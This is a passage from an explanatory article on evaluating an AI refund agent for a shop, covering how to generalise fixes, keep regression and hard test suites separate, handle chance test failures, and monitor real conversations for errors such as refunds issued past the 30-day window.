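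The fix also has to work in other situations. Huang and colleagues point out that the same error can look different from task to task. For example, an agent that analyses data but never exports the CSV file makes the same error as one that queries a database but never exports the JSON file. To test the fix more widely, the shop can vary the products and dates, and have Ruth ask about three orders at once. It can also include a kettle that arrived 31 days ago, to check that the fix hasn't caused the agent to wrongly refund that one too.

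Finally, the change may have broken something else. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, warn that a change can be correct where it is made and still break assumptions elsewhere. Their repair program, which fixed 71.3% of the failures in their tests, checks each proposed change against the rest of the workflow before running it. With the new field, the refund agent might seem to have all the information it needs, stop reading the policy and miss the $100 limit. The shop should run all its scenarios on both the old and new versions and compare the results.

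There is some evidence that better diagnoses lead to better repairs. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to a program that turns an agent's failures into written instructions for later tasks. Across four set-ups, success rates on 100 spreadsheet tasks were 6 to 15 points higher than with the program's own diagnoses. With only 100 tasks, the smaller gains could be due to chance, but all four set-ups improved.

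### Regression suites and hard suites

The shop then adds the scenario to its regression suite, a collection of tests for things the agent already does correctly. The agent should pass nearly every run, so failures can show that a new model, prompt or tool has broken something that used to work. A 90% pass rate on this suite is probably a reason to stop a release. Developers can measure improvement with a separate suite of tasks the agent often fails, where a 30% pass rate may be good progress.

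If the shop combined the two suites, a gain on the hard tasks could hide new failures on the old ones. Suppose the combined suite has 50 tasks of each kind, and a new version passes ten more of the hard tasks but five fewer of the old ones. The total rises by five, even though five kinds of customer request that used to work now fail. When the agent passes a hard scenario reliably, the shop can move it to the regression suite and replace it with a harder one.

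A single failure in a regression suite can happen by chance, even if nothing has broken. If an agent passes each of 50 scenarios 99% of the time, there is a 39% chance that at least one fails in a single round (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The shop can rerun the failed scenario 20 times with both the old and new versions before deciding whether the new one is worse. It shouldn't just rerun the scenario until the agent passes, because that would also let through an agent that now fails half the time.

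### What production monitoring adds

Tests contain only situations that somebody thought of or a program generated. Monitoring the agent with real customers can reveal new kinds of failure and how common each one is. It also shows whether a fix that worked in the simulation works in the shop. If an incident looks serious, the shop can recreate it as a scenario with an invented customer and investigate it there.

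User complaints are a useful place to start because they often describe what went wrong. In one of SIRCA's examples, a user asks why the agent used a value of 40 when the configuration specifies 42. The method traces the number back through the calculations to the step where the agent assumed it without checking. Jiang and colleagues tested SIRCA on 50 traces from telecommunications work that contained complaints like this. It found at least one true cause in 47% of the traces. But on average only about 20% of the steps it named were true causes, compared with 23% for two simpler methods, so an engineer would still have to check its suggestions.

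Customers are also less likely to report mistakes that benefit them. Someone whose refund the agent wrongly refuses may complain, but someone who gets $28 back for a 45-day-old kettle probably won't. The shop can find such refunds by searching its real database for any issued more than 30 days after delivery. To find mistakes that leave no such record, such as a false statement about the policy, it has to read a random sample of conversations, including ones where the customer seemed satisfied.
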